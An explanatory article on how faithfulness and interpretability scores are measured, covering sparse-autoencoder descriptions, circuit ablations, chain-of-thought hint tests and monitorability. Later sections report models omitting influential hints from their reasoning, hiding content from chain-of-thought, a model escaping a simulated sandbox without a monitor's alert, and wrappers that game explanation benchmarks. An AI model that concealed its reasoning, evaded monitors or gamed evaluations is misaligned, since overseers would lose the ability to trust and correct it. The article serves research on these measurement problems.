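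Random inactive passages are mostly easy to tell from active ones. Suppose a feature is active only in passages that report a missed payment. One passage in 10,000 does so, while one in 100 concerns personal finance. Fifty random inactive passages would include half a finance passage on average, so the vague description "personal finance" would score about 99.5% in a test that also had fifty active passages. Yet in the whole collection of texts, the feature would be active in only one of every 100 passages that fit the description. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that some of their scoring methods need a better choice of inactive passages.

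A description's score also depends on which active passages the evaluator tests. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written only from the strongest examples were concise and specific but often failed on passages that activated the feature weakly. An evaluator who tested only the strongest examples would miss this failure.

### The random-network test

If auto-interpretability scores reflect what a network has learned, they should fall when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this on Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of the networks:

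- the ordinary trained network;
- the same network with every weight replaced by random noise, matched to the mean and variance of the original weights;
- a similar random network that kept its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the input and output;
- the network as it stood before any training;
- a control, in which the trained network received fresh noise in place of each token's embedding, so that no token looked the same twice.

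The researchers sampled 100 features from each autoencoder and used Llama 3.1 70B both to write the descriptions and to judge them. They mainly reported the fuzzing score, which is the chance that the judge rates a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing would score 0.5.

In many settings the trained and random networks scored about the same. For the largest model, their results overlapped while the control stayed near chance. The pattern was similar for detection scores and for several measures of how well the autoencoders rebuilt the network's activity.

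The features suggest why. In the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter network, one responded to the word "papers" and another to "trainers". A random network still turns each token into a consistent pattern of activity, and an autoencoder can find an easily described feature for that pattern. The control had no consistent patterns to find, so its scores collapsed. The paper suggests that random networks preserve the sparse structure already present in language, or even amplify it, and its experiments on artificial data gave some support to both ideas.

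The score for the "papers" feature is accurate, since the description does predict when the feature is active. But a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found something the network learned.

The study's criticism applies less to small models. In the smallest ones, random networks scored relatively low, and the gap between trained and random networks narrowed only as the models grew. Heap and colleagues note that in 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that the scores clearly separated trained from random networks with a single layer. This is only partly reassuring, because people most want to understand the larger models.

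A different measurement did separate the cases. Token entropy measures how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens:

token entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are each token's share of the feature's total activity. With base-2 logarithms, a feature that responds only to "papers" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas. In random networks, it was usually lower and did not rise this way.

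High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the noise control had high entropy everywhere. But only the trained networks had features with both high entropy and a high score, which means those features responded to many different tokens and still fit a description. Heap and colleagues conclude that the average score hides this difference. They do not claim that autoencoders fail to find learned features.

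### What a high score does establish

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomized parts of the autoencoder. Each feature has a direction, the pattern of activity the autoencoder adds when the feature is active. In one version, the directions had to stay close to their random starting points throughout training. The researchers tested 200 features from each autoencoder, using 50 active and 50 random inactive passages per feature. Feature descriptions scored an average of 0.88 for the restricted version and 0.90 for the fully trained one.

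This is less damaging than it sounds, because the limit on closeness still let each direction turn by up to 37 degrees, and the encoder, which decides when a feature is active, could learn freely. When the researchers froze a random encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the score can detect some failures. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not as a verdict on the method itself.

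The best defense of the scores is that they test a modest claim. Paulo and colleagues treat a description as a classifier and judge it by how well it separates passages that activate a feature from those that do not. A high score shows that the description predicts the feature's activity on passages like those in the test. Such a test is enough to discard bad descriptions with little effort, and it doesn't require the feature to be abstract or important.

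Even the modest claim requires checking that the judge uses the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined stored fuzzing tests for 500 random GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public library of such features. The site had cut the active passages so that the token that activated the feature most strongly was nearly always in the center. A rule that ignores the description and answers yes whenever the center token is marked reached an accuracy of 0.979, averaged over active and inactive passages, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges.

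Neuronpedia had not saved the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software's code. If the marks on inactive passages were in random places instead, the rule's expected accuracy would be 0.880, which is not reliably better than the judges. But a rule that only counts the marks, regardless of position, reached 0.969. The judges showed little sign of using the center shortcut, since they rarely followed it in the few cases where it gave the wrong answer. A separate test on 49 features did not show that the shortcut had changed which ones ranked highest. The finding mainly undermines the size of the scores, since 0.84 is unimpressive on a test where a rule can get nearly every answer right without the description.

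Chen then built a fairer test from passages cut at random points, and gave some judges descriptions of the wrong features. With a commercial model as the judge, the average simulation score was 0.331 for the right descriptions and 0.013 for the wrong ones. With a small open model, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019. This is good evidence that the descriptions contained information about the features. A simulation score of 0.33 from this test is more convincing than a fuzzing score of 0.84 from the earlier test.

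Predicting when a feature is active doesn't show what the feature does. To test a feature's effects, Paulo and colleagues changed its activity while the model was writing, and measured whether the resulting text made a description of the effect easier for a judge to guess. These intervention scores clearly separated a trained autoencoder from a randomly initialized one, and they correlated slightly negatively with fuzzing scores. One feature, for example, made the model produce words about reputation but had no simple description in terms of the texts that activated it. A low auto-interpretability score can therefore mean that the evaluator described the feature's causes when its effects were simpler to describe.

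### Stable averages and unstable features

Researchers use these scores to compare autoencoder designs and to choose individual features for closer study. The evidence is stronger for using them to compare designs.

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored about 250 features in each of two language models while varying the collection of texts, the random draw of passages, the model that wrote the descriptions and the wording. Together these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the autoencoder's design did. For simulation scores on the smaller model, the random draw alone accounted for 59% and the design for less than 7%.

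They also measured how much of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features. If the same features always scored high, this share would be 1. When they redrew the passages, the share for detection was 0.18 and 0.07 in the two models. The ten or twenty best features from one draw overlapped with the best from another about as much as chance would predict. Fuzzing agreed best with human ratings in Paulo and colleagues' study, but here it was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed (0.24 and 0.27, against 0.82 and 0.93 for detection).

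An autoencoder's average score can be stable even when scores for its individual features are not, because errors on individual features largely cancel out in an average. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026), five runs on one autoencoder with different random seeds gave an average auto-interpretability score of 0.839 with a standard deviation of only 0.004. By this estimate, a difference of 0.016 between two autoencoders is enough to be reliable. Faithfulness scores for input features likewise agreed better over whole datasets than on single images. Someone deciding whether to trust one feature should redraw the passages and score it again.

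### Loss recovered and the choice of ablation

Even perfect descriptions of every feature would leave out whatever the autoencoder failed to capture. A common measure of that loss compares how well the language model predicts text with and without the autoencoder in place. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define it as:

loss recovered = (H* − H₀) ÷ (H − H₀)

H is the intact model's prediction loss, where lower is better. H* is the loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activity in one layer, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. Replacing activity like this is called ablation.

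Suppose the loss is 3 for the original model, 3.2 with the autoencoder's reconstruction and 11 with the layer set to zero. Loss recovered is then (3.2 − 11) ÷ (3 − 11), or 97.5%. But setting a layer to zero damages the model so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the evaluator instead used the layer's average activity as the baseline, and this raised the loss only to 5, loss recovered would be (3.2 − 5) ÷ (3 − 5), or 90%. The shortfall from 100% grows from 2.5 to 10 percentage points, although the autoencoder and the harm it does are the same.

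A high value is also weak evidence that the features make sense. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder could in theory reconstruct every input perfectly with one active feature at a time, and researchers would still learn nothing about the model from it.

The choice of ablation matters even more for circuits. A circuit is a part of a network that researchers believe carries out a particular task. The most studied one, in GPT-2, completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, describe the usual score:

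circuit faithfulness = (lead of "Mary" over "John" with the rest of the network ablated) ÷ (lead in the full model) × 100%

The lead is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two names. If it is 4 in the full model and 3.2 with only the circuit working normally, faithfulness is 80%.

The evaluator must choose what replaces the activity outside the circuit, a step called ablation. Replacing it with zeros removes everything, including general information, such as that a name should come next. Replacing it with average activity over many similar sentences keeps that general information and removes only what varies, such as which name is correct. Using activity from another sentence with different names has much the same effect. A circuit tested with zeros must therefore supply the general information as well as the correct name. Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit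 has to perform depends on the ablation. They found that scores were highly sensitive to seemingly minor changes in procedure, and that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had used the same procedure.

This score also depends on the baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) subtracts the fully ablated model's result from the top and bottom of the fraction. If the fully ablated model still favored "Mary" by 1, the 80% above would become (3.2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1), or 73%.

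These percentages can exceed 100% if the removed parts of the network favor "John", and they fall below zero if the circuit by itself favors "John". In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), where a perfect score is 1, a circuit found automatically on sentences with two people scored 0.07 on such sentences and −0.62 on sentences with three.

Easier ablations can also give good scores to worse circuits. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that substituting activity from other inputs made good scores much easier to get than substituting averages did, but describes the resulting circuits as unsatisfying. The paper's final circuits did well with averages but still fell short on causal scrubbing, a stricter test.

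High faithfulness also does not show that the intact model relies on the circuit. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that other components may compensate when the circuit is removed, and adds a score for the damage done by ablating the circuit itself. Faithfulness and this added score parallel sufficiency and comprehensiveness for input features, and they can disagree for the same reason.

Other recent work reports more comparisons instead of defending one procedure. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, gives results for several ablation methods and compares each circuit with random ones of the same size. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) made a similar comparison for 75 circuits, and each outperformed all 100 random circuits it was compared with. Unlike a faithfulness percentage alone, this comparison rules out that any part of the network of that size would do as well.

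### Suites of scores

In SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues take the same approach to autoencoders, grading more than 200 of them, from seven designs, on eight measures. These include loss recovered, an auto-interpretability score and tests of whether changing a few features alters one concept without disturbing others. The Matryoshka design, which learns features at several levels of generality, was slightly worse than some rivals at reconstructing the network's activity with few features, but did best on five of the eight measures at the usual settings. A researcher who looked only at reconstruction would have rejected it. Karvonen and colleagues say that their measures cannot be meaningfully combined into a single score.

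Chanin audited six of the SAEBench measures and recommends abandoning two. At some settings, both gave autoencoders lower scores the longer they trained. One of them measures whether removing features can rid a classifier of a misleading association, such as that between gender and profession. On artificial data with known features, this measure ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of 35 trained ones.

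Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench* because they considered benchmarks based on language models too noisy to show which designs are better. The data can't be used to check auto-interpretability scores, because its features are random directions with no meaning to describe. Average auto-interpretability scores are repeatable, but nobody has compared them with known features in this way.

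The audit also found that the measures agreed moderately when the autoencoders were very different (an average rank correlation of 0.44) but hardly at all when they were variants of one design (0.08). Most published improvements are small variations of this kind. Even the most reliable measure distinguished the variants poorly. It tests whether a few features are enough to recognize a concept, and uses 113 datasets, up from five in an earlier version.

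## What does a faithfulness percentage for a model's written reasoning measure?

A chain of thought is already in ordinary language, so it doesn't need labeling as an internal feature does, but it can still leave out what produced the answer. To calculate many published faithfulness percentages for chains of thought, researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Such a percentage measures how often a model discloses one known influence, and it depends heavily on what counts as disclosure.

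### The hint test

The test has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a particular option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favors A.
3. They keep only the influenced cases, in which the model's answer moves to the hinted option.
4. A person or a program reads the reasoning in those cases and decides whether it acknowledges the hint.

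acknowledgment rate = influenced cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced cases

If a model changes its answer to the hinted one on 200 of 1,000 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint in 50 of those cases, its faithfulness rate is 25%, calculated from those 200 questions only.

The test partly gets around the problem that nobody knows a model's true reasons. The researchers planted one of those reasons, so they know one thing a faithful account should include.

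In April 2025, Anthropic published results from a test of whether two reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before answering, acknowledged hints in that reasoning. It adapted the test from 2023 work by Turpin and colleagues. On average, its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. According to *Reasoning for No Reason*, an article about the study, the hints took six forms, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, decided whether the reasoning referred to them.

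R1 looks more faithful than Claude on average, but less faithful on the hints that would worry an overseer most. These hints offered improperly obtained information, for example by telling the model that it had gained unauthorized access to a system. Claude's rate on them was 41% and R1's was 19%. The reasoning that left out the hint was on average substantially longer than the reasoning that mentioned it, so a preference for short answers does not explain the omissions.

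Some answers also move to the hinted option by coincidence. If 30 of the 200 cases above were coincidences and none of the 50 acknowledgments came from them, the hint influenced only 170 answers and the true rate is about 29%.

A low rate is stronger evidence than a high one because it shows that the reasoning often omits something that changed the answer, at least on questions like those in the test. A high rate shows only that the reasoning mentions the kind of hint the researchers planted. For example, a lending model's reasoning may always mention a planted note from a bank manager but never mention that the applicant's postcode affected the decision.

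Anthropic also cautions that its questions were too easy to require written reasoning. On a harder task, a model might have to write down what it relies on.

### Three classifiers, three percentages

Deciding whether a text acknowledges a hint sounds simple. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, tested how far the percentage depends on the classifier, the program that makes this decision. He used 498 questions, 300 from a general-knowledge benchmark and 198 from a set of graduate-level science questions. He combined each question with five kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers, and gave them to 12 open-weight models with between 7 billion and 1 trillion parameters. In 10,276 cases the answer moved to the hint. Young then ran three classifiers on all of these cases:

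- A pattern matcher looked for 38 kinds of phrase, such as "the professor suggested". It found an acknowledgment in 74.4% of cases.
- A pipeline started with the same patterns and passed the cases without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. It found an acknowledgment in 82.6%.
- Claude Sonnet 4 read every case and decided whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. It found an acknowledgment in 69.7%.

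The pipeline's rate could not have been lower than the pattern matcher's, because it accepts every match and then adds cases. The more informative comparison is between the pipeline and Sonnet 4. To measure their agreement, Young used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

| Kind of hint | Influenced cases | Pipeline | Sonnet 4 | Kappa |
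|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone's opinion (sycophancy) | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer (consistency) | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Data attached to the question (metadata) | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Grading code that reveals the answer (grader) | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Improperly obtained information (unethical) | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |
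| All | 10,276 | 82.6% | 69.7% | 0.28 |

For sycophancy hints, the pipeline and Sonnet 4 gave the same verdict in 56.5% of cases. If each had accepted the same number of cases but picked them at random, they would have agreed 53.7% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.565 − 0.537) ÷ (1 − 0.537), or 0.06. Only the pipeline found an acknowledgment in 883 cases, while only Sonnet 4 found one in 2 cases. Random errors would not produce such a lopsided split.

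The overall percentage also depends on the mix of hints. Sonnet 4's 69.7% gives more weight to the kinds of hint that changed more answers, and weighting all five kinds equally would give 63.3%. One set of Young's figures needs caution, because the pattern matcher's rates for the five kinds of hint imply an overall rate of about 82%, but he reports 74.4%.

The choice of classifier also changed the order of the models. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 with the pipeline (98.9%) and seventh with Sonnet 4 (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth (71.9%) to third (81.0%). The two rankings had a correlation of 0.67, but with only 12 models the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.16 to 0.90, which is too wide to establish how well such rankings usually agree.

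Even with a single classifier, the acknowledgment rate can mislead someone who wants to know how often a model conceals an influence, because it covers only the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. With Sonnet 4 as the classifier, DeepSeek-R1 had a slightly higher rate than MiniMax-M2.5, 74.8% against 73.1%. But on the same 2,490 combinations of question and hint, R1 switched to the hinted answer 1,193 times and MiniMax only 554 times. R1 therefore left a hint's influence unacknowledged about 301 times, and MiniMax about 149 times.

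Young had no human labels to show which classifier was right. The pipeline's language models also received at most 4,000 characters of each chain of thought, so they may have missed acknowledgments in longer ones.

### Mention and dependence

Young traces the disagreement to whether "acknowledge" means mentioning the hint or presenting the answer as depending on it.

Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, then adds that its own analysis of the chemistry also leads to B. The pattern matcher accepts this because it finds the reference to the professor. Sonnet 4 rejects it because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible.

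The test's design supports the stricter reading if the question is whether the model's account is true. The model gave a different answer without the hint, and B is wrong, so its claim to have reached B independently is probably false. If the claim were true, the hint would have played no part and there would be no influence to acknowledge. But someone who only wants a warning that an outside suggestion was present doesn't need the model to admit that it used the hint, because the mention of the professor is enough to prompt a closer look.

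The classifiers can't simply be ranked from lenient to strict, though. When a model wrote that D seemed to fit "the expected format", the pattern matcher found no reference to the metadata hint, while Sonnet 4 classified the phrase as an implicit reference. That classification seems lenient, since the phrase might have nothing to do with the metadata.

Young recommends that researchers publish the full classification method and report a range, such as 69.7% to 82.6%, instead of a single value. A range is better than one unexplained percentage, but it covers only the classifiers someone happened to try. A reader who knows which meaning of faithfulness matters would learn more from the rate for that meaning.

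### Why DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39%, 74.8% and 94.8%

DeepSeek-R1's faithfulness rate was 39% with Anthropic's classifier. In Young's study, it was 74.8% with Sonnet 4 as the classifier and 94.8% with the pipeline. Both of Young's figures come from the same 1,193 cases, so the 20-point gap is entirely due to the classifier.

The 39% differs from both in many more ways. Anthropic used a different version of the model, different prompts and six kinds of hint instead of five. Some of its hints pointed to correct answers, while all of Young's pointed to wrong ones. Young's introduction also describes the 39% as a result for sycophancy hints, but Anthropic reported it as an average over all its hints.

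Young concludes that the three numbers measure different things and do not contradict one another. That fits the gap between 74.8% and 94.8% but is less convincing for the gap between 39% and 74.8%, because a Claude model was the judge in both studies. Both classifiers would have to be run on both sets of answers to tell how much of the 36-point difference comes from the definition and how much from the hints, the prompts or the model version. The three numbers do not show that R1 became more honest between 2025 and 2026.

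### Changing the reasoning

The hint test looks for an omission in the text. Other tests edit the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes, much as removal-based scores do with input features. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short and made the model answer at once, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue. If the answer stays the same no matter how much of the reasoning they remove, the model probably did not need it.

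These tests measure whether the model relies on its written reasoning, not whether that reasoning is accurate. A model may be able to do a sum in a single step and still write out correct working, so deleting the working would not change its answer. It may also rely on all the sentences it wrote but omit the hint that led to them.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, try to cover both failures without designing a new hint for every task. They ask how information gets from the prompt to the answer. In faithful reasoning, it passes through the chain of thought. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut directly from the prompt to the answer. They set three requirements:

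- Sufficiency: the reasoning by itself determines the answer.
- Completeness: for someone who has the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

Sufficiency here concerns text the model wrote, unlike the sufficiency score for input features. A separate model reads only the reasoning and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The sufficiency score is the entropy of those probabilities, which is low when the reasoning points clearly to one answer.

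For completeness and necessity, the researchers block one of the two routes inside the model and compare its answer probabilities before and after:

KL-DE = D(answer given prompt and reasoning ‖ answer given reasoning only)

KL-Nec = D(answer given prompt and reasoning ‖ answer given prompt only)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A low KL-DE is good because it suggests there is no shortcut, and a high KL-Nec is good because it suggests the model uses its reasoning.

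Suppose a lending model refuses an applicant with probability 0.9 when nothing is blocked. Blocking the direct route from the prompt to the decision lowers the probability to 0.6, while blocking the reasoning leaves it at 0.9. KL-DE is then 0.9 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.4), or about 0.23, and KL-Nec is 0. These results suggest that the model decided directly from the prompt and that its written reasoning made no difference.

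Jia and her colleagues also calculate how sensitive the answer is to tiny changes in each token. Grad-DE is the prompt's share of the total sensitivity (lower is better), and Grad-Nec is the reasoning's share (higher is better).

To check these scores, the researchers compared two models on difficult science questions where a hint had changed the answer. Four language models judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence. By that standard, Qwen3-8B was faithful in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Only the entropy score and the two gradient scores also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful. KL-Nec showed a clear difference in the opposite direction, because hiding the reasoning changed Qwen3-8B's answers less.

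Jia and colleagues conclude that KL-Nec is too biased to rely on alone, possibly because the hint in this test's prompts gave the answer, so a model could reach that answer again without its reasoning even if it had discussed the hint openly. In a model trained to repair code, KL-DE rose and fell with the model's certainty in its answer, which makes it hard to read as a measure of shortcuts. The researchers therefore use the gradient scores as their main measures, but still recommend the KL scores where only the developer has access to the model's weights.

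The validation only weakly supports the scores that passed. It used just two models, so a score unrelated to faithfulness would have a 50% chance of ranking them correctly. It also compared the scores against an acknowledgment rate, which has the classifier problems that Young found. However, the gap between the two models was 35 points, more than any of the 12 models in Young's study shifted between the pipeline and Sonnet 4.

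### Monitorability as a different target

Some developers have stopped treating faithfulness as the main goal. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain why OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, prefers monitorability. They ask whether a monitor, usually another language model, can predict a property of a model's behavior from its reasoning, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

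Their example is a model doing long multiplication that uses 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. Its written reasoning is not completely faithful because it omits a step of the calculation, but a monitor that can fill in that step can still follow it. Conversely, reasoning that contains all the relevant information doesn't help a monitor that cannot interpret it. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor, and a better monitor can raise it without any change in the model.

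In a December 2025 paper, OpenAI introduced a summary score called g-mean², the square of the geometric mean of two rates:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

The true positive rate is the share of misbehaving cases that the monitor flags, and the true negative rate is the share of harmless cases that it doesn't flag. If a monitor flags 80 of 100 cases of cheating and doesn't flag 90 of 100 honest ones, g-mean² is 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72. A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores 0. That is an advantage over plain accuracy, which would be 99% for a monitor that flags nothing if only 1% of cases were cheating.

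Multiplying the rates also discards information. A monitor that catches 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest cases also scores 0.72, although it misses half as much cheating as the monitor in the first example and raises twice as many false alarms. The score doesn't reflect how common cheating is either. If 10 of 1,000 cases involve cheating, the first monitor would raise 107 alerts, and only 8 would be real.

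Some of OpenAI's tests resemble the hint test. The researchers change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the result. If a hint raises the rate of a particular wrong answer from 20% to 50%, its total effect is 0.3. The hint therefore causes only 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60%, of those wrong answers. The other 40% would have occurred anyway, so a monitor that does not attribute them to the hint has made no mistake.

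This calculation is unreliable when the effect is small. The researchers ran each problem 30 times with the change and 30 times without it, and at first kept every problem on which the behavior became more common. When the change has no effect, about half of the estimates will still come out positive by chance, and the monitor will appear to miss an influence that never existed.

Guan and colleagues now use 60% of the runs to decide whether the effect is large enough to keep a problem, and calculate the score from the rest, so that a chance result that gets a problem selected does not also inflate its measured effect. Before this change, monitorability had seemed to fall late in a training run in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). With the new procedure, fewer than 10% of problems still showed a reliable effect from about training step 600 onward, too few to report a score.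 The apparent decline was due to noise, not to the model becoming better at concealment.

### What system cards report

OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would include monitorability results in future system cards, the safety documents that developers publish with their models. It also added them to the cards of four earlier models: o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI plots g-mean² against the length of the reasoning, separately for different kinds of test, so even this summary score is a set of curves rather than one number per model.

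Anthropic has said in its system cards that the hint test no longer works because newer models do not use the hints, although this is disputed. If a model almost never follows a hint, its acknowledgment rate is calculated from only a few cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Besides an aggregate result, the card gives results for each test environment and separates ordinary conditions from adversarial ones, in which OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. It also compares monitors that see only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. The card reports that Astra, though less monitorable, was also less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

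The Astra card also includes controllability, which measures how well a model can follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. Low controllability is desirable because a model that cannot shape its reasoning on request probably cannot disguise it. But OpenAI noted in March 2026 that low controllability does not guarantee monitorability. A model may leave important information out of its chain of thought without controlling what it writes there.

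OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (November 2026) studied controllability and a second proxy, no-CoT capability, which is how difficult a problem the model can solve without writing any reasoning. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated text could increase controllability.

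The study calls both measures imperfect proxies. They measure what a model could leave out of its reasoning, whereas g-mean² measures how well a monitor did on particular tests. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it all out. The proxies are useful because they can give warning before a monitor starts to fail. Based on them, OpenAI expects more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

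### The AI Security Institute's separate measures

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests models before release, uses a broader definition. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Reasoning text is only one source of that evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) tracked several properties that make monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than they had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the same conclusion as a trend across properties, not a fall in one index.

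According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The previous best was about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of the problems' difficulty, not how long the model took.

AISI's own earlier estimate for Astra was 30 minutes, but AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider range of tasks and estimated that Astra succeeds half the time at a difficulty of probably 15 to 40 minutes, and possibly anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. Astra's limit is hard to locate with those tasks because it solved nearly all of them. All these estimates are above the earlier 6 minutes, so the evidence that the figure rose is stronger than the evidence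 for how much it rose.

AISI also asked models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to sustain it over tens of thousands of words. The result applies only to models under explicit instructions, and AISI gave no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

In a third test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

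The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs in the weakest one. The 45% is a better guide to how well the monitor copes with a model that tries to escape, while the 16% is a better guide to how often this model would succeed if someone asked it to. Neither figure applies to escapes that required the most complex actions, because the monitor caught nearly all of those escapes.

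## Can a score rise while the explanation stays the same or gets worse?

Yes, researchers have raised faithfulness scores several-fold without changing the explanations. They have also built explanation methods that rank first on one score and last on another. Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, predicts this kind of failure.

A developer can raise an explanation score in three ways without improving the explanation. They can change the model so that its responses to the test inputs raise the score, or change the explanation method to suit the score. They can also leave both unchanged and either choose the most favorable settings or report only the most favorable scores.

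### Changing the model

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by wrapping ordinary text classifiers. Their tasks included Movies, which asks whether a film review is positive, and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. Each explanation listed the 10% of words ranked most important.

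The wrapper contains a detector, a second model that recognizes three kinds of input. The wrapper returns the classifier's own output for an ordinary text, 100% confidence in the original prediction for the named words alone, and 0% for a text with those words removed. For the film review in the earlier example, comprehensiveness would rise from 0.6 to 0.9, and sufficiency (where lower is better) would fall from 0.1 to −0.1.

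| Task and explanation method | Comprehensiveness before | After | Sufficiency before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies, attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Movies, integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Movies, LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| BoolQ, attention | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.01 | −0.16 |
| BoolQ, integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| BoolQ, LIME | 0.09 | 0.73 | −0.08 | −0.26 |

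The classifiers' F1 scores (a measure of accuracy) on ordinary texts stayed at 92.4 and 58.4. Sufficiency hardly changed on Movies because the classifier was already about 86% confident when given only the named words, which left little room for improvement.

The wrapper also raised scores for words highlighted at random. The main results list identical scores for random highlights on Movies and BoolQ, which may be a copying error, but the effect also appears on MultiRC, another reading task. The wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random highlights on MultiRC from 0.10 to 0.75, while the best genuine method without a wrapper scored 0.31.

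The trick works because these scores depend on how the model responds to altered inputs that it never receives in use. The detector can usually spot these inputs, so the wrapper can change the answer without affecting any user. The detector doesn't have to be very accurate. On a task about medical trials, it classified only 79% of inputs correctly, yet comprehensiveness for random highlights rose from 0.05 to 0.65.

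The score is still accurate in that the wrapped model's confidence drops sharply when the named words are removed. But people use comprehensiveness to learn what the model relies on when it reads a whole review, and with the wrapper in place, the score no longer shows that.

### Explanations that encode the answer

Another way to inflate a score is to hide the answer in the explanation. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which one network selects a few important features and a second network predicts the answer from them. One such system recognized handwritten digits with 96% accuracy from a single pixel. A pixel's value contains far too little information to identify a digit, but the first network had already identified it and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel.

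Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to catch this. They train a separate evaluator on inputs with random features missing, so it learns what the features usually indicate but not the selector's code. The score is high if the evaluator can predict the right answer from the selected features alone.

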